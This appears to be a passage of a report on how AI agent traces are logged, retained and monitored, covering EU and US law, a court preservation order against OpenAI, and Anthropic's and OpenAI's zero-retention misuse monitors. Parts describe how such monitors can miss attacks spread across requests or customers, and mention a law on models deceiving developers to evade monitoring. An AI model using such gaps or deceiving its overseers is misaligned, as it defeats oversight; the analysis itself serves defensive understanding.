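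So the bank wouldn't have to log the text of every payslip. For a credit agent, it could record the model version, the tools called, the times, the score and the reviewer's decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The bank's log might show that an employee approved a score but not whether she had opened the file. Recording whether she opened it would make the log more useful, but would also capture more about how she works.

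*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep an AI system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a bank that deploys a system doesn't have to obtain the provider's copy. Banks must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires them to keep.

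### Does the six-month minimum override privacy law?

Storage limitation may require a company to delete personal data in less than six months. The six-month minimum in Article 26 of the AI Act applies "unless provided otherwise in applicable Union or national law", and the article mentions data protection law in particular. The amended Article 2(7) adds that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act, and that the Act doesn't affect the GDPR, apart from special provisions such as one on correcting bias.

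There are two ways to read this:

- **The minimum wins.** The GDPR lets companies keep data to meet a legal duty, and the AI Act creates one. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The difficulty is that the exception for data protection law then has little to do, because the GDPR doesn't set fixed periods.
- **Storage limitation wins.** The GDPR's general rule is itself a law that "provides otherwise", so personal data must go as soon as they stop being useful. But then any company could argue its way out of the minimum.

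The first reading seems more likely, since legislators presumably meant the six months to have some effect. No court can rule on it in an actual case before the duty begins. Even if that reading is right, it justifies keeping only what belongs in the log. A bank that copied whole payslips into its log couldn't cite Article 12 to justify keeping them, because Article 12 doesn't require them.

The bank can avoid most of the conflict by keeping two records. It could delete document text after 30 days and keep a log of run codes, tool names, times and decisions for six months. If an applicant asked for erasure in the second month, the bank could refuse to erase the log but would need another reason to keep any document text. The Act sets no maximum retention period, so after six months the bank again needs a purpose for each item it keeps.

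### Monitoring after sale and reporting incidents

Article 72 also requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform in customers' use, throughout each system's life (SpringLex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*, 2024). The data may come from deployers, so the bank might have to send its supplier data on its agents' errors. Weekly counts would often be enough, but a supplier trying to find the cause of an error might ask for traces. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, three months before the logging duty starts.

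Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* normally allows 15 days from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that this reporting duty falls only on providers. But a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. Banks that are providers and already report incidents under equivalent EU rules need to report only breaches of fundamental rights, such as a credit agent discriminating against applicants with foreign names.

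Until it has told the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. If it replaced the model before then, investigators would face the same problem as in the July incident, where they had transcripts but couldn't run the model behind most of the attack.

Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting, because the postponement covers the chapter on high-risk systems but not the one on incidents. But the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the reporting duty probably has little effect before then. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on reporting by August 2025 but didn't publish a draft until the following month (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

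### The anti-money-laundering rule

The bank already has a longer duty under EU anti-money-laundering law, whether or not it uses AI. For five years after a customer relationship ends, it must keep the documents it used to check the customer's identity. From July 2027, a new regulation applies the same five-year period to people the bank refuses. At 300 refusals a day, the bank would hold identity records on about 550,000 refused applicants after five years.

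The rule covers the evidence from identity checks, not everything the agent wrote. The bank can therefore keep the passport scan in its customer file and still delete the agent's trace. But the new regulation also requires records of how the bank assessed suspicious cases, including those it decided not to report. If the flag "possible forged document" led to such an assessment, the bank may have to keep the flag for five years even though a reviewer cleared the applicant. Because it couldn't then delete the flag, it would have to attach the reviewer's decision to it.

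### Rules for the companies that make the models

Other laws apply to the makers of the most capable models, however customers use them. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to document and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to report these incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and to keep the related documentation for at least five years.

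California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required them to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*), but the governor vetoed it. A narrower law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents from January 2027.

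One kind of incident that developers must report under California's law is a model using deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This applies only if the model deceives the developer outside a test designed to provoke it, and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. To detect such deception, the developer needs records of what the model did. Those records might contain personal data, but the report needs very little of it, because it concerns the model and not the customer. Neither California's law nor New York's requires a provider to store its customers' conversations.

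### How a court overrode OpenAI's deletion promises

A copyright case led to a much larger store of conversations than any of these laws require. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of their work. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats, and that evidence was therefore disappearing every day.

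On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, according to *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

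The preservation order covered the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT and most business use through OpenAI's programming interface. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for universities, or business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store their prompts and outputs. These exemptions left out the users with the least power to negotiate privacy terms. One user tried to intervene, claiming that the order amounted to mass surveillance. The judge refused, reasoning that an order to retain documents in a private lawsuit is not mass surveillance. A district judge upheld the order in June.

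The parties later agreed to end it, and the court approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI no longer had to save new chats as of 26 September, but it still had to keep the chats it had already set aside and continue saving chats from accounts the publishers had identified.

The publishers also wanted to read some of the logs, and in November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case and offered to search for relevant ones. The district judge rejected its appeal in January 2026. He held that the court had protected users by limiting the sample, requiring OpenAI to remove identifying details, and restricting who could see the chats. He also noted that users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI, unlike people whose calls are secretly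 recorded.

Those protections help, but as with traces, removing names may not be enough to hide someone's identity. Someone who asks for help with a letter to her employer about a rare illness may still be recognisable.

Suppose the bank normally deletes traces after 30 days and receives a similar order. It would hold traces on 300,000 applicants on the day of the order and 1.66 million after 136 days, which is how long OpenAI had to save new chats. If the order came from a US court, the bank would also face a conflict of laws, because under the GDPR a legal duty is grounds for keeping data only if it comes from EU law or the law of an EU member state. The bank might still justify keeping the traces to defend itself in the lawsuit, but it would have to show that it needed them.

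### What governments can obtain

Several authorities could ask for records of the same run. The amended AI Act gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, power over AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. Its inspectors can enter business premises and copy records, and it can order a company to retain any data the office needs to check compliance. The office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act. Cooley notes that financial institutions generally remain under their own supervisors. If the bank bought a finished agent from the company that made the model, the AI Office could inspect that company's records while a financial supervisor inspected the bank's.

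Police can also obtain records through the EU's rules on electronic evidence. Since August 2026, these have let judicial authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over stored data, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The authorities can also order the provider to preserve data while they prepare a request. The rules probably cover an AI provider that stores customers' data, but they exclude banking services, so police would need other powers to get the bank's own copy. US warrants can reach data that American companies store abroad, which could include a European bank's records held by an American provider.

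American law also sometimes lets a provider give the authorities information they haven't demanded. According to de Mello Barreto, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) allows this when the provider reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The ECPA doesn't clearly require a provider to tell anyone, so each company decides which threats are serious enough to report.

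### Should AI companies have to report misuse?

A company can ban someone who tries to design a virus with its model, but that person can move to a competitor that doesn't know about the attempt. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, De Mello Barreto therefore considers a central reporting system focused on catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. He looks to two US laws as models.

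The child-abuse reporting law requires online services to report abuse material they find to a national centre, but it doesn't require them to look for it. This helps the law comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government but not from searches a company chooses to make. In *United States v. Rosenow*, an appeals court held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

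A reporting law meant to increase oversight might reduce it, because a company can avoid making reports by not looking for anything to report. The company could also move its models onto users' own devices, or use encryption that stops it from reading conversations.

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to record customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1974. The act covered specific kinds of transactions, had a clear link to law enforcement, and gave the government no direct access to the records without legal process. A similar law for AI would require providers to keep certain records of high-risk use, and investigators could obtain those records with a court order.

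The main objection is that a conversation with an AI system reveals far more than a bank transfer. Older cases held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected the location records that phone companies hold. Since then, courts have considered how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether collection is automatic and hard to avoid. De Mello Barreto thinks AI conversations raise concerns on all three points, but least on the third, because people still choose what to type.

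That view was reasonable for chatbots in March 2025, but it fits always-on personal agents less well. Arnold & Porter describes agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Duet (launched in October 2026), that connect to a user's email, calendar and payments and check them throughout the day. Users choose to switch these agents on, but they don't choose each piece of information that enters the record. The constitutional objection is therefore stronger now than when de Mello Barreto wrote.

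He responds by proposing safeguards. Software would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, and companies couldn't send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk. They would delete records after a set time unless a warrant required them to be kept, and police couldn't use the data for lesser crimes. Independent boards would watch for wider use, and people could sue over improper access. He also argues that clear rules might protect privacy better than the present arrangement, because a company that is unsure of its duties may now give the government more than the law requires.

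This last argument is persuasive, but the scanning safeguard creates a legal problem. If the law required companies to scan, the search would no longer be voluntary, and they would lose the defence that saved the child-abuse law. Software also has to read every conversation to find the few that match.

Errors are another problem, because deciding whether a chemistry question is part of a weapons plot takes judgement, whereas a bank can tell exactly when a cash deposit exceeds $10,000. Even in finance, where the reporting rules are decades old, US institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. If an AI service handled 100 million conversations a day and its scanner wrongly flagged 0.05% of them, it would report 50,000 harmless conversations a day unless people checked them first. A duty to report only a few extreme harms, and only after a trained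 person has confirmed the case, would be much easier to defend than one triggered by a scanner.

### The case against a large store of traces

Critics of detailed logging argue that thieves can steal stored traces, courts and governments can demand them, and companies can find new uses for them. All three risks grow as more traces are stored, and they exist whether or not the original monitoring was well meant.

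The OpenAI case is strong evidence for the second risk. The publishers weren't investigating any user, and the users had done nothing to become part of the lawsuit. Agents' records may be more attractive to litigants than chat logs because they put a person's activity in one sequence. Arnold & Porter gives the example of an agent that orders lunch for an employee and a client and then drafts the expense claim. The agent's record could become evidence in a dispute over expenses and could also reveal private appointments. The company may be unable to obtain that record if the employee uses a personal account.

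People also can't assume that what they type into an AI tool is confidential. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality in documents he had made with a consumer AI tool, partly because of its privacy policy. He also lost legal protection for his lawyers' advice that he had typed into the tool. A business contract with stricter terms might lead to a different result.

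The risk of theft is harder to measure. A well-protected archive may be safer than a smaller one on an employee's laptop. But a breach of the bank's traces would expose passports, salaries and suspicions of forgery together, so even a small chance of a breach is a good reason to keep fewer traces. New uses of the traces are the easiest of the three risks to prevent within one company because the GDPR restricts them, though teams that want training data will still be tempted.

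However, deleting records can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Applicants who appeal may need the records, and so may a regulator checking whether the bank refuses people because of their surnames. If the bank has deleted everything, it may be the only one to benefit. These needs don't justify keeping the payslips of the 9,700 people a day whom the bank accepts.

How the bank files its traces also affects how much a court might make it keep. OpenAI had to save so many chats partly because nobody could say in advance which ones contained the publishers' articles. If the bank files its traces by date, outcome and agent version, it can offer to preserve, for example, the refusals made by one version in March and ask the court to let it delete the rest.

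## How do AI companies monitor customers who do not want their data kept?

Providers usually check each request from these customers as it arrives and then discard the text. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that this wasn't enough for their most capable models, because some attacks only show up across many requests. Each company designed a system in which software searches stored requests for patterns. The customer controls the storage or the encryption keys, and the provider's staff see only a short alert. The customer then has to investigate, which works well if someone has stolen the customer's login but badly if the customer is misusing the model. Neither company included error rates in its announcement.

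### What zero data retention leaves out

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after it replies. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because thieves can't steal text the provider no longer has, and courts can't make the provider hand it over. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers ZDR on its consumer plans.

Zero data retention agreements limit what a provider stores, but its software still reads every request. Even for customers with these agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. If its automated systems flag a chat or session, it may also keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

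At the 0.05% error rate from the earlier example, those systems would wrongly flag about 250 of the bank's requests a day. After two years, Anthropic could hold the text of about 180,000 of these requests, even though the bank has zero data retention. The real rate may be far lower, but the terms don't include an error rate.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions only one exception, for images that software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images so its staff can check and report them.

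ZDR also covers only some features, and an agent is more likely than a chatbot to use the ones it leaves out. The table shows how Anthropic's ordinary ZDR terms apply to the bank.

| What the bank's agent does | What Anthropic keeps despite ZDR |
|---|---|
| Sends text and receives a reply | Classifier results, and the text if it is flagged |
| Fills in a form with a fixed format | The form's structure, for up to 24 hours after its last use |
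| Submits a batch of applications for later processing | The batch data, for 29 days |
| Runs code on Anthropic's servers | The data involved, for up to 30 days |
| Uploads passport scans to Anthropic's file store | The scans, until the bank deletes them or they expire |
| Runs on Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service | The transcripts, until the bank deletes them |

Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* describes similar gaps at OpenAI, where stored conversations, files, batches and videos have separate retention rules. Neither company's promise covers outside tools, so the firm that screens the bank's applicants against sanctions lists can keep any data its own contract allows.

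Customers can easily step outside a ZDR agreement by accident. Anthropic blocks most unsupported features for customers who have set up their accounts under US health privacy law, but customers with ZDR can't rely on an error message to warn them. If one of the bank's engineers let the agent run code on Anthropic's servers, payslips could stay there for up to 30 days without anyone at the bank noticing. The bank should block those features in its own software. It should also check which tools its employees use, because Anthropic stores transcripts from apps such as Cowork, which run on employees' computers, for six years by default.

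### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which is only for approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology.

Customers could not use zero data retention (ZDR) with either model. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless it is investigating a safety problem or has a legal duty to keep them. The policy affected organisations that had negotiated ZDR, which could keep that arrangement only by staying with older models. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

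By April, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a company report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt it too.

On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its frontier models, and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to make this possible. It noted that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. OpenAI didn't name Anthropic, but Axios compared the two companies in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

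Anthropic's customers had meanwhile explained what was wrong with the 30-day rule. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, they generally accepted the security argument but had practical objections:

- A provider that stores data is one more company to vet. Customers would have to tell their own clients about it and rewrite contracts.
- Some rules restrict who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Customers wanted their own trained and cleared staff to review flags.
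- Anthropic's automated monitoring might not meet the standards of the customers' regulators.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. In response to objections, Anthropic moved storage and human review to the customer, but it kept the 30-day retention period and automated reading of the text. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) is therefore only partly right to describe this as Anthropic backing away from its requirement.

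Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable with ordinary ZDR until EFS was ready. That meant checking each request separately and then discarding it, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier argument that this wasn't sufficient for these models. Anthropic had also given stolen customer credentials as a reason for keeping data, and a thief can misuse an established company's login as easily as anyone else's. So even if Anthropic judged that established companies were unlikely to attack anyone, the concession looks like a commercial decision to accept some extra risk for a few months. It applies only to customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

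EFS opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI had planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, along with a technical white paper. By November, according to Metz, it was also running early tests of "private inference", which would hide prompts from OpenAI even while its models processed them.

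### How each system would handle a stolen key

Suppose a thief copies the bank's API key, the password that its software uses to reach the model. Over ten days, the thief sends 200 requests to plan a break-in at another company. In one, the thief asks how a type of login system works, and in another, the thief asks for a script that lists the machines on a network. In the same ten days, the bank's own agents send five million requests.

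With ordinary ZDR, the provider's software checks each of the 200 requests once. If none looks dangerous by itself, any danger they pose together goes undetected. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic keeps all 200, so its software can connect them and its staff can read the flagged text to decide whether the alert is correct. But Anthropic also holds the details of every applicant the bank has processed that month.

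With EFS, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The bank sets up storage in its own cloud account. It chooses the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit log.
2. After each request, Anthropic's system writes a sealed record to that storage and deletes its temporary copy. The record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning.
3. Software scans a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or of stolen credentials. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that it runs occasional 15-minute scans.
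4. If the software finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It doesn't include the prompts or responses.
5. The bank's security team receives the case. Anthropic receives an alert too, but its staff can't open the records.
6. The bank investigates, cancels the stolen key and reports back to Anthropic.

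Published accounts of step 6 are hard to reconcile. Abdullahi reports that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts, but Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the customer's staff can't read the sealed records directly. The most likely explanation is that the bank looks up the identifiers in its own logs. In that case, it must keep a second, readable copy of each run for as long as the sealed one. If it deleted its logs after seven days, the security team would have no readable record of a request from day one when an alert about it arrived on day ten.

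This would also be awkward in the stolen-key example, because the thief's requests went straight to Anthropic without passing through the bank's software, so the bank's logs wouldn't contain them. The security team could still work out that 200 requests had come from somewhere else and cancel the key, but someone would have to unseal the records to learn what the thief was planning.

OpenAI's design is similar, though its August announcement is less detailed. The text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI then learns the category and severity of the problem, while the customer gets the full alert and investigates with its own records. OpenAI may use what it learns to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can appeal by sharing information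 of its choice.

A customer who controls the encryption keys must still let the scanning software use them, because the software has to decrypt the text to search it. But the customer can refuse access to anyone else, or withdraw it from everyone.

Google also sells access to Claude, and on the version of the service that Google manages, Google, not Anthropic, processes the customer's data. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google then runs the EFS safeguards itself and that the whole data flow stays within Google's environment. Amazon does the same for customers of Bedrock, its service for accessing AI models. A bank's privacy notice may therefore have to name a different company depending on where the bank buys the same model.

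| | EFS on Anthropic's platform | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | EFS on the platform Google manages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Customer's cloud account | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | Customer's storage on Google Cloud |
| Who controls the keys | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Who runs the scans | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| Whether the provider's staff see the text | No | No, unless the customer shares it | No |
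| What the provider learns | That there is an alert, plus monitoring metadata | Category and severity | Not described in detail |
| Who investigates | Customer, which reports back | Customer | Customer |
| How a customer can contest a flag | By reporting its findings | By sharing information of its choice | Not described |
| Who pays for storage | Customer | Not announced | Customer |

An appeal can undo some of the privacy that the system provides. If OpenAI suspended the bank's account because of a flagged payslip, the bank might have to show OpenAI what the payslip said to clear its name, and the applicant would lose some privacy as a result. The bank could limit this by sending only the relevant steps, with names and numbers blacked out.

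### What customers pay

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but cloud companies charge customers for storing, reading, writing and moving data. Turow expects these fees to be insignificant compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage. The earlier estimates for the bank support his view, since storing 30 days of traces would cost $9 a month, or about $230 if each record repeated the whole history of the run. If the scanner read each record once and the bank paid 9 cents per gigabyte leaving its storage, transfer fees would add $27 to $690.

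The staff time needed to review alerts could cost far more. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's staff could do some of this work. An analyst at Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), similarly argues that, under OpenAI's system, ZDR moves the burden of investigating to the customer.

Customers also lose some features. Anthropic says EFS doesn't change the model's behaviour, prices or rate limits, but customers can't run sessions on its hosted agent service or submit new batches under EFS. A customer that supplies its own encryption key also can't make the most capable models answer in a guaranteed format, which would probably be useful for an agent that fills in account forms. The bank could still run its agents, but it would need its own software to manage each run and check the format of the answers.

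### Does finding a pattern require stored text?

Anthropic and OpenAI agree on more than their announcements suggest. Anthropic argues that software can't find an attack spread over many requests if it analyses each one separately and then discards it. OpenAI also says that some serious risks only become clear when several interactions are viewed together. The Greyhound analyst says that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some data. In August the companies disagreed about who should hold the evidence, but since September they have mostly agreed on that too.

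It's less clear that the "something" has to be the full text. Under ordinary ZDR, Anthropic already keeps classifier results, and a provider could look for patterns in those. Suppose a classifier gives harmless requests an average risk score of 0.02, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 0.05, and gives the thief's requests an average of 0.04. One request reveals almost nothing. But the average of n requests from the thief will stand out from normal traffic by

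z = d × √n / s

standard errors, where d is the difference in average score (0.02) and s is the spread (0.05). For 20 requests, z is 1.8, which harmless traffic would reach by chance about once in 27 groups of that size. For 200 requests, it is 5.7, which would almost never happen by chance. So scores alone could expose the thief, if the requests were otherwise independent.

However, the calculation assumes that the monitor can identify which 200 requests to average. The thief is using the bank's key, so those requests are mixed with five million harmless ones. Averaging over all of them shrinks the difference to a z of about 0.04, which is too small to detect. To separate the two groups, the monitor needs other information, such as the network address each request came from or the subject of the text. An onboarding agent doesn't ask for scripts that list machines on a network, so software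 that can read the text would quickly detect such requests.

Scores also can't help if each request looks harmless on its own, because then d is zero and no number of requests will reveal the pattern. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports OpenAI's example of requests that look like ordinary research when read separately but like a cyberattack when read together. Anthropic is right that a monitor needs the text, or a good summary of it, to catch such an attack.

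There is fairly good evidence that attackers spread their work out. Pogorelec describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. But this case doesn't show how many such attacks companies would catch by keeping data for 30 days, or how many more than if they kept it for seven.

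OpenAI's claim that software can find patterns without its staff seeing the text is plausible, since providers already scan billions of words that nobody reads. But if nobody at the provider can read a flagged conversation, the provider learns that its software was wrong only when a customer reports the mistake. It also can't check for misses by having people read a sample of what the software cleared. Anthropic also promises not to train its classifiers on EFS data, which protects applicants but prevents the company from training the monitor directly on its mistakes in real traffic.

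Neither announcement explains how the software would handle an attack spread over several customers. If a thief used keys from five banks and sent 40 requests with each, each bank would hold a fifth of the evidence in its own storage. Anthropic originally argued that keeping data let it connect activity across accounts. It may still be able to compare alerts from the five banks, but there won't be any if each bank's 40 requests look harmless.

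The bank could prevent this theft more simply by having the provider accept its key only from the bank's own network. The stolen key would then be useless elsewhere, and nobody would have to read anything to stop the thief. But that wouldn't help against a thief inside the network or an agent that misbehaves while using its own key.

### When the customer is the suspect

Both designs assume that the customer wants to find the culprit. It usually does when an outsider has stolen a key, and this is the best argument for sending alerts to the customer. The bank's security team knows what its agents are supposed to do, so it can recognise the thief's requests sooner than Anthropic's staff could. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Wells Fargo's security chief welcomes this division of labour because the bank keeps custody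 of its data while Anthropic runs the detection.

A customer could be a small firm that claims to test other companies' security but really breaks into their systems. The Safety Case would go to that firm and identify the transcripts that looked suspicious. The firm could then change its methods, delete the records, withdraw the encryption key or report that the alert was a false alarm. The provider wouldn't have a copy of the transcripts, so police would have to get them from the suspect.

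The provider would still have its own alert and could close the account, but it would have trouble telling criminals from honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of its customers do security work and one is a criminal. If the monitor flags 90% of criminals and 2% of honest firms each month, it will usually flag about 20 honest firms and the criminal. All 21 will probably report that their work was legitimate. Someone who could read the transcripts might identify the criminal in an afternoon. Without the transcripts, the provider has to believe every customer it flagged, close all 21 accounts, or ask all 21 for evidence and treat a refusal as suspicious.

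Asking customers for evidence is probably the best of these options. OpenAI's announcement lets customers choose what to share, but the provider could make continued access depend on a satisfactory answer. It could also require customers to use storage that stops anyone from deleting records before the 30 days are up. A guilty firm could still refuse to unseal its records, but it would lose access, and an investigator with a court order could still request them.

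Eligibility rules reduce the problem. Both companies offer these arrangements only to customers they have approved, and a criminal would find it easier to open a consumer account. Anthropic also requires EFS for some riskier work. For example, customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock must use it before they can get Anthropic's special access for cybersecurity work. This requirement makes sense because these customers get more dangerous help than others, but their harmless and harmful requests also look the most alike.

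A thief who takes over the bank's whole cloud account is harder to deal with than one who has copied an API key, because they might be able to delete the stored records and intercept the alert before the security team sees it. The bank could keep the records in a separate cloud account with different administrators and send alerts to a system the thief doesn't control. Anthropic also receives a copy of the alert, so someone outside the bank would know that something is wrong. Because the records are sealed, a thief who copied them wouldn't automatically be able to read 300,000 applicants' files.

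The same precautions would help against a dishonest employee. If the suspect works on the security team, the bank should also show each case to someone outside the team, such as an internal auditor.

### Which error rates are unpublished

Anthropic and OpenAI have published fairly detailed figures for some of their other monitors, but their announcements of these two systems contain almost none. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details, including on how it would deal with false positives. Customers deciding whether to rely on either system would need to know:

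- what share of attacks spread over many requests the software detects, and how much of that detection depends on having 30 days of history
- how many false alerts a customer of a given size can expect each month
- how often a provider suspends an account on the basis of a signal alone, and how often it reverses the decision on appeal
- how often customers mark an alert as false, and how often they turn out to be wrong

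The companies could hide invented attacks in test accounts and compare how many the monitoring software finds with shorter and longer histories. This would show how much a longer history helps, without exposing anyone's data. If seven days of history caught nearly as many attacks as 30, keeping data for 30 days would be hard to justify under data protection law.

The other figures depend on customers' reports. Companies have little reason to publish their own false alarms, but Anthropic already receives the outcome of each case and could publish totals. Abdullahi says that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS in private testing, so some early results should exist.

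Customers also have to trust the providers' statements about who can read their data. The Greyhound analyst considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible and thinks the hard part is verifying it. A customer's audit log shows that software opened a record, but not what the software did with the text afterwards. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software running on it, could partly close this gap.

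Anthropic's terms also leave unclear whether the company can keep flagged content from customers who use EFS. The clause that lets it keep such content for up to two years applies "regardless of arrangement" and makes no exception for EFS. But Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners retain copies once the data have moved to the customer's storage. The clause may predate EFS or cover only content that the real-time checks flag. A bank that chose EFS to keep its data away from Anthropic should get the answer written into its contract.

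### What changes for the bank's applicants

For an applicant, EFS is better than the 30-day rule because one fewer company holds her passport details. It is worse than ordinary ZDR because 30 days of sealed records still exist, covering about 300,000 applicants and 600,000 other people at any time. The bank can't tell applicants that this is "zero retention", because the phrase refers only to what Anthropic keeps.

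The bank also becomes responsible for data that it may be unable to read. It can't search sealed records for the partner's name if she asks for a copy, or black out the union dues on one payslip. The time limits help a little, because the bank normally has a month to answer, and if it deletes sealed records after 30 days, most of what the partner asked about will be gone by then. But a regulator might not accept waiting as a way to handle requests, especially if the bank could find the right record through its own logs and delete it early.

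The GDPR would also require the bank to justify storing this data. The supplier's requirement is a weak reason, because the bank could choose another supplier or an older model. Detecting stolen keys and misbehaving agents is a better reason, since the bank has its own interest in both. But the bank would still have to explain why it needs the full text of every payslip for 30 days, when no one has published evidence that a shorter period would catch fewer of these problems.

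As with its own traces, the bank can avoid much of the difficulty by blacking out union dues and other people's names before any data reach the provider. Reading passports and electricity bills probably doesn't require Fable, so the bank could also run the onboarding agent on an older Claude model, for which ordinary ZDR is still available, and use Fable only for work that needs it.

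## Can a monitor work without seeing or revealing personal data?

A monitor can avoid revealing personal data when it looks for patterns that many runs share, but not entirely when it looks for one harmful run, because an alert about one run is information about one person. In both cases, software usually has to read the text first. Two techniques partly avoid this. Private matching against a list of known threats takes little compute but finds only what is on the list, and computing on encrypted text is still far too slow for a language model that reads long traces.

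### Learning about many runs and catching one

The bank may want to know how its agents behave in general, such as how often they misread foreign payslips. Removing any one applicant from the data would hardly change the answer. The bank may also want to catch the one agent that a forger has tricked into opening an account today, which depends entirely on data from one run.

A technique that hides each person's influence on the result therefore suits the first job but undermines the second. The two jobs are easy to confuse because a company may use one tool, with different settings, for both.

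### How Clio summarises conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. It has five main steps:

1. **Extraction.** A small model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. **Clustering.** Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are similar.
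3. **Minimum group sizes.** Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Description.** A larger model reads a sample of answers from each group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
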